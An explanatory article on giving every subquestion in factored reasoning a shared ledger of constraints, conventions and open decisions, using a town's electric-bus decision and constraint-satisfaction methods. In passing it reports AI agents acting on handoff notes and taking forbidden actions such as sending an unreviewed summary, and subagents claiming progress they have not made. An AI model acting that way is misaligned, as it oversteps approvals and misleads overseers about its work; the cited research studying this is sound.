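# Passing a shared assumption ledger to every subquestion in factored reasoning

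## What is a shared assumption ledger, and why would factored reasoning need one?

Factored reasoning means answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions. Separate workers, human or AI, answer the subquestions while seeing only a small part of the whole, and someone then combines the answers. A shared assumption ledger is a list of global constraints, chosen conventions and open decisions that every worker receives, so that the separate answers fit together. "Ledger" is a descriptive label, not an established term. People who build such systems call much the same thing a contract, context file, glossary or task ledger.

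### Factored cognition and HCH

The research non-profit Ought developed the best-known form of the approach, called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* begins with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up a fact or weigh a few considerations, but cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Each copy might in turn have 100 assistants, and so on. Ought wanted to find out which problems this arrangement could solve using only "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture.

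Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* turns the thought experiment into a problem about algorithms by making three simplifying assumptions. Workers are well motivated, they all have the same background knowledge, and each is available for only about 15 minutes before leaving the pool for good. Each worker can then be treated as a function from one string of text to another. A worker does a tiny job, such as reading three sentences and reporting whether the first two imply the third, or looking at the first step of a plan and thinking of one way it could go wrong. Ought asks whether enough of these jobs, composed in the right way, could match any other method of solving a problem. It thought it reasonable to expect that they could not, at least not in full generality, but considered this a useful goal.

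In a May 2018 talk, Ought described a setup in which each worker sees a workspace containing one question and can write notes, ask subquestions or reply. A different person answers each subquestion in the same kind of workspace, which produces a tree. A node of this tree is one worker answering one question, a branch is a subquestion together with everything below it, and a node's context is whatever the worker can read while answering. Workspaces are isolated from each other except for the questions passed down and the answers passed back up.

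The idealised version of the tree is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016) by imagining a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano proposed this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

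It is not obvious that such a process ever stops. In a comment below Christiano's post, the user Vaniver describes a strategy that should stop. Each copy either answers its question or, if the question is too complicated, divides it, consults HCH on each part, and works out the overall answer from the replies. Copies communicate up and down the tree but hardly ever across branches. Vaniver points out that the tree could therefore prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Repeating a proof is merely wasteful, since a valid proof is valid in every branch, but when branches have to choose something, they may choose differently.

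### Why anyone wants small contexts

A node that reads little takes few resources to run, and it can run in parallel with the others because it waits only for its own subquestions. It is also easier to automate. Ought knew of only one concrete way to get training data for deliberation, which was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. If the same context comes up twice, a system can reuse the earlier action, as Ought proposed in its 2018 talk. Small contexts make each step easier to check, because a worker who leaves after 15 minutes can't build up important unrecorded knowledge, and a reviewer can see everything that went into the step. There is also a security argument for small contexts, which matters most for HCH.

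*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took the idea close to its limit with the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A small language model chose each move in a fresh call, and the researchers repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. By their formula, a model that errs on one move in 100 would err on about one in a million with this voting rule, if its errors are independent and there is only one rival answer. The full run contained no errors. This kind of voting depends on small steps. When each call must produce a long sequence of moves, two calls seldom produce the same one, and the expected cost of running the model grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

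But every prompt in that experiment contained the overall strategy for solving the puzzle, along with the current position of the disks and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues included the strategy to test whether models can execute a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. So even a design that aims for minimal context at each step gave a million steps the same text, in effect a ledger with one entry.

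### Two correct answers and a wrong total

Some questions barely need a shared assumption ledger. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker computing 351 × 5019 asks one subquestion about 300 × 5019 and another about 50 × 5019, then adds up the parts. Each product has one right value regardless of who computes it, but many practical subquestions have a right answer only after someone has made a choice.

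Suppose a town is considering whether to replace 40 diesel buses with electric ones. One branch estimates the benefits over 12 years, such as cheaper fuel and cleaner air, and another estimates the costs, such as more expensive vehicles and new chargers. Both measure yearly differences from staying with diesel. In this invented example, the benefits are $1.0m a year and the costs are $0.9m a year.

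To add up sums from different years, each branch has to discount them, which means counting later money for less than money now. A sum that falls due in *t* years is worth that sum divided by (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the discount rate. For an equal payment at the end of each of 12 years, the present value is therefore

payment × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−12) / *r*.

The multiplier is 7.94 at a rate of 7% and 9.95 at 3%. If the benefits branch uses 7% and the costs branch uses 3%, the benefits come to $7.94m and the costs to $8.96m. The node above them subtracts, gets a loss of $1.02m, and recommends keeping the diesel buses, even though the benefits exceed the costs in every year.

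| Rate for benefits | Rate for costs | Benefits | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3% | $7.94m | $8.96m | loss of $1.02m |
| 3% | 3% | $9.95m | $8.96m | gain of $1.00m |
| 7% | 7% | $7.94m | $7.15m | gain of $0.79m |
| 3% | 7% | $9.95m | $7.15m | gain of $2.81m |

(Illustration. Rounding comes last, so some rows differ by $0.01m from the subtraction of the rounded figures.)

A common rate multiplies both streams by the same number, so it cannot change which one is larger. With the mixed rates in the first row, the multiplier for costs is about 25% higher than the multiplier for benefits, so the project would show a gain only if its yearly benefits exceeded its yearly costs by more than that percentage. The reverse mix in the last row gets the sign right but nearly triples the gain. A reviewer of a single branch would find no error in either case, because each branch is correct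 on its own and the mistake comes from combining branches that use different rates.

The example is simpler than a real fleet purchase because its costs arrive evenly over the 12 years, so any rate gives the right sign as long as all branches use it. A town that pays for its buses up front has most of its costs early and its benefits late, so the answer can depend on which rate the branches share. The branches still need to use the same rate, but that alone doesn't guarantee the right answer.

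Two careful branches could easily pick different discount rates from official US documents. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, lists real discount rates from 1.1% for three years to 2.0% for 20 and 30 years, and notes that cost-effectiveness analysis often calls for rates of this kind. It allows interpolation, which gives about 1.7% for 12 years. A branch that only costs the buses could reasonably use that figure, while one that values a transport project's benefits could just as reasonably follow the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) and use 7%. With these two rates, the illustrative loss grows to $1.76m. Branches could also use different price years. Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, reports that the state values in its appraisal tool use a 4% rate and 2021 dollars, while the federal values use 7% and 2024 dollars.

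USDOT settles such matters in advance for everyone. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), its presentation for applicants to a freight and highway grant programme, prescribes a 7% discount rate for all benefits and costs and recommends 2024 as the base year for all data. It also requires that the costs and benefits cover the same project, so that nobody claims the benefits of a whole scheme while counting only the costs of the part the grant pays for. Under these rules, an applicant could give the traffic forecast and the construction estimate to two consultants who never meet, and their numbers could still be added together.

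### What goes into the ledger

A ledger does the same job for the branches of a tree. Each item in it is an entry, and there are three kinds.

A global constraint is a condition that the combined answer must meet. For example, the town might cap total spending on vehicles, chargers and building work at $60m. This cap applies to the gross bill, not to the yearly differences in the calculation above. One branch's share of the bill doesn't show whether the whole plan stays under the cap.

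A convention is a choice among acceptable options that every branch of an analysis must make the same way. In the bus case, the ledger could specify 2026 prices and a 3% discount rate, though another town could defend a different rate. With these entries, both branches would have used 3%, and the node above them would have calculated the gain of $1.00m.

An open decision is a choice that affects several branches and that nobody has made yet. The buses could charge overnight at the depot or during the day along the route. Depot charging tends to need larger batteries, while route charging needs equipment in the streets, so the choice affects the branches that price vehicles and construction. If neither branch is told that the choice is open, they may assume different answers without saying so, and the town may end up with a budget for small batteries and no chargers on the route. With the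 decision in the ledger, each branch can price both options or state which one its figure assumes.

The tree could sometimes do without a ledger and sort out such conflicts afterwards. If the workers on the two branches had reported their discount rates along with their totals, an attentive worker above them would have noticed the mismatch and asked again. But that worker would have had to know which assumptions to compare, and the work already done at the wrong rate would be lost. Ought warns in its taxonomy that every worker may act sensibly in the context they see while some failures go unnoticed, because no one can see the big picture. It suggests letting workers inspect the tree around them. In its example, a worker who does not know which unit to return looks at the computation further up and concludes that square metres would be most useful. This works if something further up settles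 the matter. Nothing in the bus question settles the discount rate, so two workers could inspect the same tree and still use different rates unless someone chooses one and passes it to both.

AI systems already pass such choices along. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), one AI agent hands out the work of translating mathematics into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It can give each subagent read-only background files before the subagent starts. These can include a style guide, which is a set of conventions, and a list of statements known to be false, with their counterexamples. The list works much like a constraint, since no proof in the project may rest on those statements. Without shared decisions, AI agents can come into conflict just as the two bus branches did. But a ledger cannot prevent every such conflict. When one branch needs the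 actual result of another, a list of assumptions cannot replace that result. The first question in *When to Use Subagents* (2026) is whether a task's dependencies allow it to be split at all.

Every entry also adds to what each node must read. The discount rate matters to the branches that value money over time, but if all nodes receive the same list, a node that only has to count how many buses fit in the depot must read it too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent writes a script that starts many subagents at once, with no communication between siblings. It identifies each subagent's re-reading of the shared document context as the dominant recurring cost. Software can store the common text to lower the bill, but the text still takes up room in every context. If the node is a person with 15 minutes, reading the ledger leaves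 less time for the question.

Having every node read the ledger also weakens the advantages of small contexts. Ought wanted the visible part of a workspace to stay within a fixed size, and a ledger that grows with the project fills more of that space. A recorded answer is safe to reuse only when the context is the same, and a new entry changes the context of every node that receives it, even if the entry is irrelevant to that node. These problems are minor for the bus question, which needs only a handful of entries. But a ledger long enough to settle every shared choice in a large project would give each node much of the big picture that Ought hoped its workers could do without.

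## What does a ledger contain, and how does it reach each subquestion?

A ledger entry has to be short, because every worker who receives it must read it, but a worker who has never met its author must also be able to apply it. "Discount rate: 3%" is short, but the reader can't tell whether the 3% is a decision or a suggestion, which sums it applies to, or whom to ask if it looks wrong. To settle these questions, each entry has seven fields: an identifier, the kind of entry, its content, its status, its scope, the reason for it, and who may change it. This format brings together fields that programmers and designers of AI agents already use in various combinations.

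### The fields of an entry

Four entries for the bus question could look like this. The "top node" is the one that answers the town's original question.

| Identifier | G1 | C1 | C2 | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Global constraint | Convention | Convention | Open decision |
| Content | Vehicles, chargers and building work cost at most $60m in total | Discount future sums at 3% a year, leaving out inflation | State all sums in 2026 prices | Do the buses charge at the depot or along the route? Until the top node decides, price both |
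| Status | Settled | Settled | Settled | Open |
| Scope | Branches that price vehicles, chargers or building work | Branches that add up sums from different years | Branches that report money | Branches that price vehicles, chargers or building work |
| Reason | The council will not borrow more | The town used 3% for its last large purchase | The manufacturers quoted in 2026 prices | Nobody has yet collected the prices that would decide it |
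| Who may change it | The council | The top node | The top node | The top node |

(Invented example.)

The closest precedent is the architecture decision record, a short file in which programmers note one design choice. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) proposes a numbered record with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. Nobody reuses a number, and a reversed decision stays in the collection, marked as superseded. The context is included because a newcomer who doesn't know the motivation for an old decision can only accept or change it blindly. The reason in C2 serves the same purpose. It lets a worker who receives new quotes in 2027 prices see that the entry may need another look, which the words "2026 prices" alone would not. But Cognitect allows one or two pages per record, and a worker with 15 minutes has time for only a clause.

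Ledger entries should be concrete enough that someone can check whether an answer complies. Anthropic similarly advises users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to write standing instructions like "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly".

Experimental evidence supports keeping the status separate from the content. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a vendor summary that nobody may send before a security review. One agent identified the condition, the next step produced a handoff note, and another agent acted on the note without seeing the full policy. In their main example, the missing approval still appeared in the note, but as a formality, and the last agent asked to send the summary.

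The researchers then repaired 64 handoff notes by adding a stop label, the unmet condition, the authority that could lift the restriction, and a permitted alternative. Over 128 runs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Omitting only the stop label raised the rate to 7.0%, while omitting any one of the other items left it at zero. Part of this effect comes from the set-up, because the acting agent was told to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as optional. A ledger can copy that rule by telling all workers that "settled" is binding. The evidence for naming who may change an entry is weaker. When the notes omitted the responsible authority, the agents recognised the restriction in 92.2% of runs, compared with 99.2% for the full repair.

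### From the parent to the branches and back

The node that splits a question is the parent of the nodes that answer the parts. It can use the ledger in six steps:

1. Before splitting, list the choices that two or more subquestions would otherwise make separately.
2. Settle each choice for which there is already enough information, and note the reason.
3. Mark the remaining choices as open and list their options.
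4. Attach to each subquestion the entries that apply to it.
5. Collect each answer together with the identifiers of the entries it used and any further assumptions the worker made.
6. Look for contradictions among the assumptions, and resolve them before combining the answers.

A child that splits its own question follows the same steps, starting from the entries it received.

In the bus example, the costs branch would return "$8.96m, using C1 and C2". If its worker overlooked C1 and used the US transport department's 7% discount rate instead, the branch would return $7.15m, list 7% among its further assumptions and not mention C1. The parent could spot the mismatch without having thought to check discount rates, because the benefits branch would cite C1 and the costs branch would not.

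The first step is the hardest, because the parent has to foresee choices that may only come up during the work. For example, an electric bus might need a new battery after eight years. If the worker on the vehicle branch treats the battery as maintenance and the worker on the maintenance branch treats it as part of the vehicle, neither counts it. The fifth step can catch this if both workers report what they left out.

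A ledger can't catch an assumption that a worker doesn't notice making. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that summarised short passages of a novel and then summarised the summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A worker in that position has no reason to list "hand means marriage" as an assumption.

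### Four ways to deliver an entry

The simplest way to attach entries is full broadcast, in which every node gets the whole ledger. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a team of AI agents under an orchestrator, the agent that plans the work and hands it out. The orchestrator begins with a "task ledger" of given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses. According to *AgentX* (2025), which compares several such systems, all the agents then receive this fact sheet and the plan. With broadcast, the orchestrator doesn't have to predict which agent will need which entry, but every agent has more to read. A project's main instruction file in Claude Code works the same way, and Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* advises keeping it under 200 lines and giving it an owner, because otherwise every team adds to it and nobody deletes anything.

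Delivery by scope gives each node only the entries that apply to it. The orchestrator in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* selects background files this way. For example, it can pass a scouting agent's memo about useful library results to the agent that will write the proof, so the second agent doesn't have to repeat the search. Claude Code can make the selection automatically by loading a rule with a file pattern only when the agent works on a matching file.

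The weakness of this method is that someone has to set each entry's scope correctly. D1 in the table goes to the branches that price vehicles, chargers and building work, but not to the node that counts how many buses fit in the depot. That node also needs D1 because depot chargers take up floor space, which is easy to overlook. Without D1, it will return a correct count for a depot without chargers, and nothing in its context will suggest a problem.

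With inheritance, a child receives whatever its parent received, plus anything the parent adds. If the building-work branch adds the convention that floor area is measured in square metres, every node below it receives that entry, while the branch that prices buses, which doesn't need it, doesn't receive it. If the depot count sits below the building-work branch, it receives D1 after all. But inherited text accumulates with depth, and an entry added in one branch never reaches another, so two branches that need the same convention can inherit it only from a shared ancestor.

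Claude Code loads instruction files from the working folder and every folder above it, and joins them with the most specific last. A file in a lower folder does not override one in a higher folder, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. A parent that departs from an inherited ledger entry should therefore name the entry, as in "replaces C1 for this branch", and the node that set C1 should be notified.

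The last method is to send pointers, short references that a node can open if it needs the content. Claude Code does this with "skills", which are stored procedures such as a release checklist. Only a skill's name and description load at the start, and the full text loads when the agent invokes it. A node in the bus tree could receive four lines, one of them "D1: where the buses charge", and open whichever looked relevant. The worker then judges relevance instead of the parent. It knows the subquestion better but sees only a title before deciding, and the worker counting parking spaces might still not think of chargers.

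### Ought's pointers and the "reflect" command

Ought proposed pointers for a different purpose, to let workers handle data too large for any of them to read. In its notation, a worker who asks a subquestion can put part of it in square brackets. The next worker sees an opaque reference in place of that part and can open it or pass it on unopened. The workers could then sort a million-element list, which no single message could hold, or summarise a book by looking at a few sentences at a time.

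A ledger entry can be passed in the same way. The benefits worker could calculate a yearly benefit of $1.0m and ask another node to discount 12 such payments at the rate in [C1], without needing to read the rate. Ought points out that if a worker acts without opening a pointer, the system can save the action and reuse it for any content the pointer might hold. So if the discount rate changed, the benefits worker's saved step would still be valid, and the system would need to repeat only the arithmetic below it. This partly answers the objection that every change to a ledger alters every node's context. But if the nodes also receive a list of titles, each new entry lengthens the list and the problem partly returns.

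Sometimes the ledger does not contain the choice a worker needs. Ought describes a command called "reflect", which turns the entire tree of workspaces into a data structure that a worker can pass to subagents and ask them about. If the structure includes the workspaces above the worker as well as those below, it can replace some messages to the parent. In Ought's square-metres example, the worker finds the right unit by starting a sub-computation with access to the worker's ancestors instead of sending the parent a follow-up question, so the parent does not have to answer or even still be available.

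This works as long as the relevant considerations are in the workspaces, not just in somebody's head. Ought also doubts that it would work for every question about a large tree. Each worker can see only a small part of the tree, so reasoning about the whole may be as hard as the original problem, and a system might need to be good at such reasoning before reflection could help it improve. Looking up a unit should be much easier, since the answer is probably a few levels up. But ten branches that need the same unit would each have to search for it, whereas a parent who thought of it in time could have written "square metres" once.

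### Passing on the answers of earlier branches

The OpenAI book summariser passed shared context from one part of the tree to another, though it had no list of decisions. Wu and colleagues split each book into about 200 passages on average, of roughly 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to summarise without knowing what came before, so they gave the model the passage along with earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, in order. A model summarising pages 5 and 6 would also read the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The researchers wanted each summary to follow naturally from the previous ones because the next level up would join them together.

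Early tests showed that this extra context helped the model predict human-written summaries. Giving it the original text of earlier passages did worse. The researchers thought the model's 2,048-token limit was too small for it to use the additional information in that text. The limit also restricted how far back the summaries could reach, and the system dropped the oldest ones first when space ran out. For example, a 600-token passage and 128 tokens reserved for the new summary leave about 1,320 tokens, enough for ten earlier summaries of the maximum length. A model working on the 150th passage would therefore see little from before the 140th, unless the summaries were unusually short.

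Recency is a poor criterion for what belongs in a ledger, because a discount rate chosen at the start of a project matters as much to the last branch as to the first. The summariser's method also requires earlier passages to be summarised before later ones, so less of the work can run in parallel, which is part of what makes small contexts attractive. But it passes along information that no parent could have listed before the work began, such as what happened in the previous chapter.

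### What to do with an open decision

A parent that finds an open choice can settle it before the branches start. This is sensible when the options hardly differ, or when the branches only need to use the same one. It is risky for D1, because the choice should depend on prices that the branches have not yet found. The parent could first ask one small question, such as what similar towns paid for each kind of charging, and use the answer to decide.

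Alternatively, the worker on a branch can ask when the choice starts to matter. The reply must then go into the ledger and to every branch within the entry's scope, or it will recreate the conflict it was meant to prevent. Asking also takes time. Ought had a similar problem with workers who wait for answers to their subquestions, because a worker who can think while waiting gets more than the allotted 15 minutes. It preferred to have a different worker continue from the notes in the workspace.

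The branch can also answer conditionally, giving one answer for each option. In the bus example, that could produce these figures:

| | Depot charging | Route charging |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | $38m | $34m |
| Chargers and building work | $14m | $23m |
| Total | $52m | $57m |

(Illustration with invented prices.)

The parent has to add figures from the same column. If the branches had worked from unstated assumptions, with route charging for the vehicles and depot charging for the buildings, the total would have been $48m, which is too little for either plan. The opposite mix comes to $61m, so the town might have rejected electric buses for exceeding its $60m cap even though both real plans fit under it.

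Each open yes/no decision can double the number of conditional answers a branch has to give. Suppose the town also has to decide whether to buy or lease the buses, and whether to keep a few diesel buses in reserve. Together with where the buses charge, that makes three decisions with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the vehicle branch may need a figure for each. But the branch that prices work in the streets depends only on where the buses charge, so it needs two versions, and a forecast of passenger numbers that depends on none of the three needs one. In general, a branch that depends on *k* yes/no decisions needs up to 2^*k* versions, however many other decisions are open (illustration). The scope field therefore reduces the number of versions to work out, as well as how much each branch has to read.

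Even the vehicle branch might need fewer than eight figures. If each choice changes the price by the same amount regardless of the other two, the branch can report one base figure and three adjustments. This fails if, say, leasing saves more on buses with large batteries.

Keeping track of what a conclusion depends on is an old idea in AI. Johan de Kleer's 1986 paper *An Assumption-Based TMS* divides a reasoning program into a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system (TMS), which records them so that the solver need not repeat them. In the assumption-based version, the TMS also records the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds. A conditional answer in the bus tree needs to include its assumptions too, as in "$34m if D1 is route charging".

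### Who may write to the ledger

If every branch could edit C1, one worker might change it to 7% while another was still calculating at 3%. Several recent systems avoid such conflicts by allowing only one writer. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents for mathematical research that work from a "task ledger" with four fields: an identifier, the task, its owner and its status. Only the orchestrator can change these fields, partly so that subagents can't use vague language to claim progress they haven't made. The orchestrator must follow fixed rules when it makes changes, and software checks that every pending item has an owner.

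This task ledger mainly lists who is doing what, and the system keeps its conventions elsewhere. A "local memory" holds temporary notation, such as the meaning of a symbol within one proof, and an agent called the Auditor clarifies notation and assumptions so that shifting definitions don't hide errors. Each subagent receives only the files it needs. The orchestrator passes these files on without reading them, which keeps its context small but means it can't detect when two files define a symbol differently. Other agents have to catch these mismatches, including one that diagnoses failed proofs and can trace a failure to them. The system solved 11 mathematical problems in two months, though this doesn't show how much the ledger contributed.

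Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Decision*, did test the effect of a ledger. Their agent answers questions that require evidence from video, audio and the web, and its ledger has four parts:

- open needs, which are things the agent still has to find out
- facts, with empty slots for values and calculations that the question calls for
- evidence, with its source and the time at which it appears
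- contradictions between observations

The original question, the answer format and the available tools stay in a separate, read-only context. In one example, the agent had to find how many days passed between the Fiji and Los Angeles scenes of a travel video. The ledger began with five open needs, including the two dates. When the agent found a title card reading "Oct 26th", the card went into the evidence with its position in the video. The final answer was 81 days.

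A critic, a separate call to the language model, examines each new observation. A deterministic program called the reducer then updates the ledger, and nothing else may write to it. When two observations conflict, the reducer keeps both. The ledger is ready only when no essential need is open, every required fact has a value and no contradiction remains. This is a strict version of the sixth step above.

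On 360 questions, the agent got 81.4% right with the ledger, 68.3% with a running summary instead, and 60.3% when it read its accumulated observations. This is good evidence that a structured record can beat free text. But a single planner worked through each question one step at a time, so the test does not show that a ledger reconciles separate branches. The open needs also differ from open decisions like D1. The agent can meet a need by finding the right date, but it can't learn by searching whether the town charges its buses at the depot, because someone has to decide that first.

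That difference affects how many writers a ledger can have. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) let all their programming agents add to a common log. An agent can publish a finding or a failed approach, each with its scope and evidence, and attach files that others open only for details. Agents never edit existing entries, so one that discovers an error adds a new entry describing when the error occurs. Before submitting, every agent must resolve any published failure that affects its own solution. On ten long command-line tasks, two agents using Claude Opus 5.5 reached 93.3% accuracy, against 81.7% for Claude Code. With four agents, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with two. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to each agent relying more on parts built by others, so that one defect could spread to several solutions.

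An open log suits findings, because a test can show which of two conflicting claims is wrong. But if two agents publish discount rates of 3% and 7%, both may have good reasons, and no test will show which rate the town should use. For conventions like this, a shared log would need an extra rule, such as letting the first entry stand until its owner changes it.

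## Which shared constraints can be checked branch by branch?

Once the ledger sets the discount rate at 3%, a reviewer can check whether the benefits branch uses it without reading the costs branch. To check the $60m spending cap, the reviewer has to consider the branches together, because every worker can know the cap and keep their own part well under it while the combined plan still exceeds it. Whether a reviewer can check an entry one branch at a time depends on what the branches share and on whether the ledger gives it a definite value.

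### Fixing what the branches share

This can be described precisely as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, a list of possible values for each one, and constraints that rule out some combinations. *Constraint Networks* (Dechter, 1992) uses a small crossword as an example. Its five words are the variables, each with a short list of candidates. Wherever two words cross, a constraint requires them to have the same letter in the shared square. The puzzle's graph has a point for each word and a line between any two that cross. The word at 2 down crosses all three across words, and 3 down crosses two of them, 1 across and 4 across.

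Suppose a different worker fills in each word. If the parent first settles 2 down as "earn", the worker on 5 across can finish alone, because only "no" begins with the right letter. But two solutions contain "earn", one with "sheet" at 1 across and "ten" at 3 down, the other with "steer" and "run". If one worker picks "sheet" and another picks "run", each has chosen a word from a valid solution, but the two words don't match where they cross. If the parent also settles 3 down as "ten", the remaining workers can fill in "sheet", "aron" and "no" without knowing each other's choices, because the three across words never cross and no constraint links them directly. In *Taking Advantage of Stable Sets of Variables in Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Freuder and Quinn (1985) build a solving method on groups of this kind and note that it might suit parallel processing.

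The general rule is easiest to state if every constraint belongs to exactly one branch. Two branches share a variable when constraints in both involve it. If every shared variable has a fixed value, a worker can solve each branch separately, and any combination of the branch solutions solves the whole problem.

Cutset conditioning exploits this effect. *Topological parameters for time-space tradeoff* (Dechter and El Fattah, 2001) defines a cycle-cutset as a set of points whose removal leaves the graph without loops. The algorithm gives values to the variables in the cutset, solves the easier problem that remains, and then tries the next combination of values. With *k* variables that can each take *d* values, there are up to *d*^*k* combinations. *On Heuristics for Finding Loop Cutsets in Multiply-Connected Belief Networks* (2013) gives the same figure. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations,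 and ten variables with three options each have 59,049. Finding the smallest cutset is hard, so in practice people use rules of thumb.

Pearl described the method for networks of probabilities in the 1980s, in *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (reissued 2013), and Dechter developed a version for constraint problems in *Enhancement schemes for constraint processing* (1990). Pearl needed only to remove the loops, not to separate the remaining pieces fully, because neighbouring variables could then exchange messages until their values settled. Isolated workers can't exchange messages, so a ledger has to fix more than a cutset does. In the crossword, fixing 2 down, which has five candidates, is enough to cut the only loop. Separating the workers completely means also fixing 3 down, which has six candidates, so there are 30 pairs to consider.

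A method in Darwiche (2013), in *Any-Space Probabilistic Inference*, is closer to a question tree. It splits a problem into two parts, fixes the variables they share, solves each part separately, and then splits each part in the same way until only single pieces are left. The result for the whole is

Σ_c *f*(*c*) × *g*(*c*),

where *c* runs over the settings of the shared variables, and *f*(*c*) and *g*(*c*) are the results of the two parts under that setting. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of shared variables, so it matters a great deal where one makes the split.

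Darwiche also defines the "context" of a part as the variables fixed higher up that occur in that part, which is narrower than everything a worker can read. When those variables take the same values again, the algorithm can reuse the stored answer. This suggests an exact rule for a ledger's scope field: a branch receives an entry if the branch's constraints mention it. Adding entries outside a branch's scope would then leave its stored answers valid. Software can find which constraints mention which variables in a formal problem, but this is harder for a question written in English, such as the depot count that turned out to need the entry on charging.

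### Trying one setting or several

Cutset conditioning tries every setting if it has to, whereas a parent who writes a ledger usually picks one. For a convention, one is normally enough, because any acceptable option will do. Other choices can turn out to be impossible. Dechter starts the crossword by assuming "hike" at 2 down, but no candidate for 1 across has an H in the right place, so the algorithm has to try another word. A parent who had written "hike" in the ledger would find out only when a worker reported that nothing fits.

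When a decision is still open, the branches can return one answer per option, as the algorithm does. Pearl calls this reasoning by cases, and notes that there is a strong argument for an action if different circumstances call for it. In the bus example, the cost was under the $60m cap with either way of charging, so the town can conclude that electric buses are affordable without first deciding where to charge them.

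The parent has to keep the cases separate until the last step. Suppose two building jobs will both finish on time if the power company connects the depot in spring, and both finish late if it does so in autumn. If spring and autumn are equally likely, each worker might average over the two cases and report a 50% chance of finishing on time. A parent who multiplies these figures gets a 25% chance that both jobs finish on time, but the correct figure is 50%, because the connection date decides both. Pearl warns against this mistake in probabilistic networks, where averaging too early amounts to counting the same information twice.

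The parent can also give the interdependent variables to a single worker instead of fixing them. Pearl finds that merging variables this way works for small loops but becomes unwieldy beyond three or four variables. Tree-clustering, a more general method, groups variables into larger subproblems that form a tree. Dechter and El Fattah report that its guaranteed running time is never worse than that of cutset conditioning and can be much better, but that it may need exponentially more memory. Similarly, in a question tree, the worker who gets the merged subquestion needs a larger context. This is sometimes worthwhile, for example when two subquestions share a dozen choices with each other and only one with the rest of the tree.

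### Conventions, totals and comparisons

A convention starts as a relation between branches, such as "the rate for benefits must equal the rate for costs". Once the parent fixes the rate, each branch can be checked against it separately, without comparing the two calculations.

A cap on a total can't be checked branch by branch. Suppose the town's buses are spread over four depots, and a separate branch plans the vehicles, chargers and building work for each depot. The parent tells all four workers that the whole plan may cost at most $60m. Each worker proposes spending $20m and passes the check because that is below $60m, but the four plans together cost $80m. The cap applies to the sum of all four costs, so it can't belong to one branch unless that branch shares a variable with each of the others. To fix those shared variables, the parent would have to know the four costs before anyone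 had worked them out.

The parent can make the check local by giving each depot a quota of $15m. If the quotas add up to no more than $60m and each branch stays within its quota, the total is within the cap. But some plans that fit the cap break a quota.

| Costs of the four depots | Each branch checks against $60m | Each branch checks against $15m | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m, $20m, $20m, $20m | all pass | all fail | $80m, too high |
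| $25m, $10m, $10m, $10m | all pass | the first fails | $55m, fits |
| $15m, $15m, $15m, $15m | all pass | all pass | $60m, fits |

(Illustration.)

The second plan might be the best available, for instance if the first depot is old and needs rebuilding. Equal quotas would still rule it out, so the town would never see it. The $60m check makes the opposite error and accepts a plan it should reject.

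Engineers have studied this problem in optimisation, and one remedy is to revise the quotas. Boyd's lecture slides at Stanford treat a constraint that couples two subproblems as a limit on a resource they share. In "primal decomposition", a coordinator sets how much of the resource each subproblem may use, solves both, and then adjusts the split. In the bus example, the worker on the first branch would report that it can't stay under $15m, and the others would report that they need only $10m each. The parent could then move the spare $15m to the first depot and ask again. This takes a second round of work, and the workers must report what they left unspent as well as whether they passed.

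Instead of setting a quota, a coordinator can set a price and solve each subproblem to find how much of the shared resource it uses at that price. Boyd applies the same idea to a shared variable by giving each subproblem its own copy and putting a price on differences between the copies. The price can converge while the copies still differ, unless the subproblems satisfy a condition such as strict convexity. The method may therefore need a final step that makes the branches agree.

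An entry's wording doesn't always show whether it limits a total. "Finish by the end of 2030" can be checked locally if the four depots are rebuilt side by side, because the project is on time exactly when every depot is. If one crew has to move from depot to depot, the durations add up and the deadline limits their total, as the spending cap does for costs.

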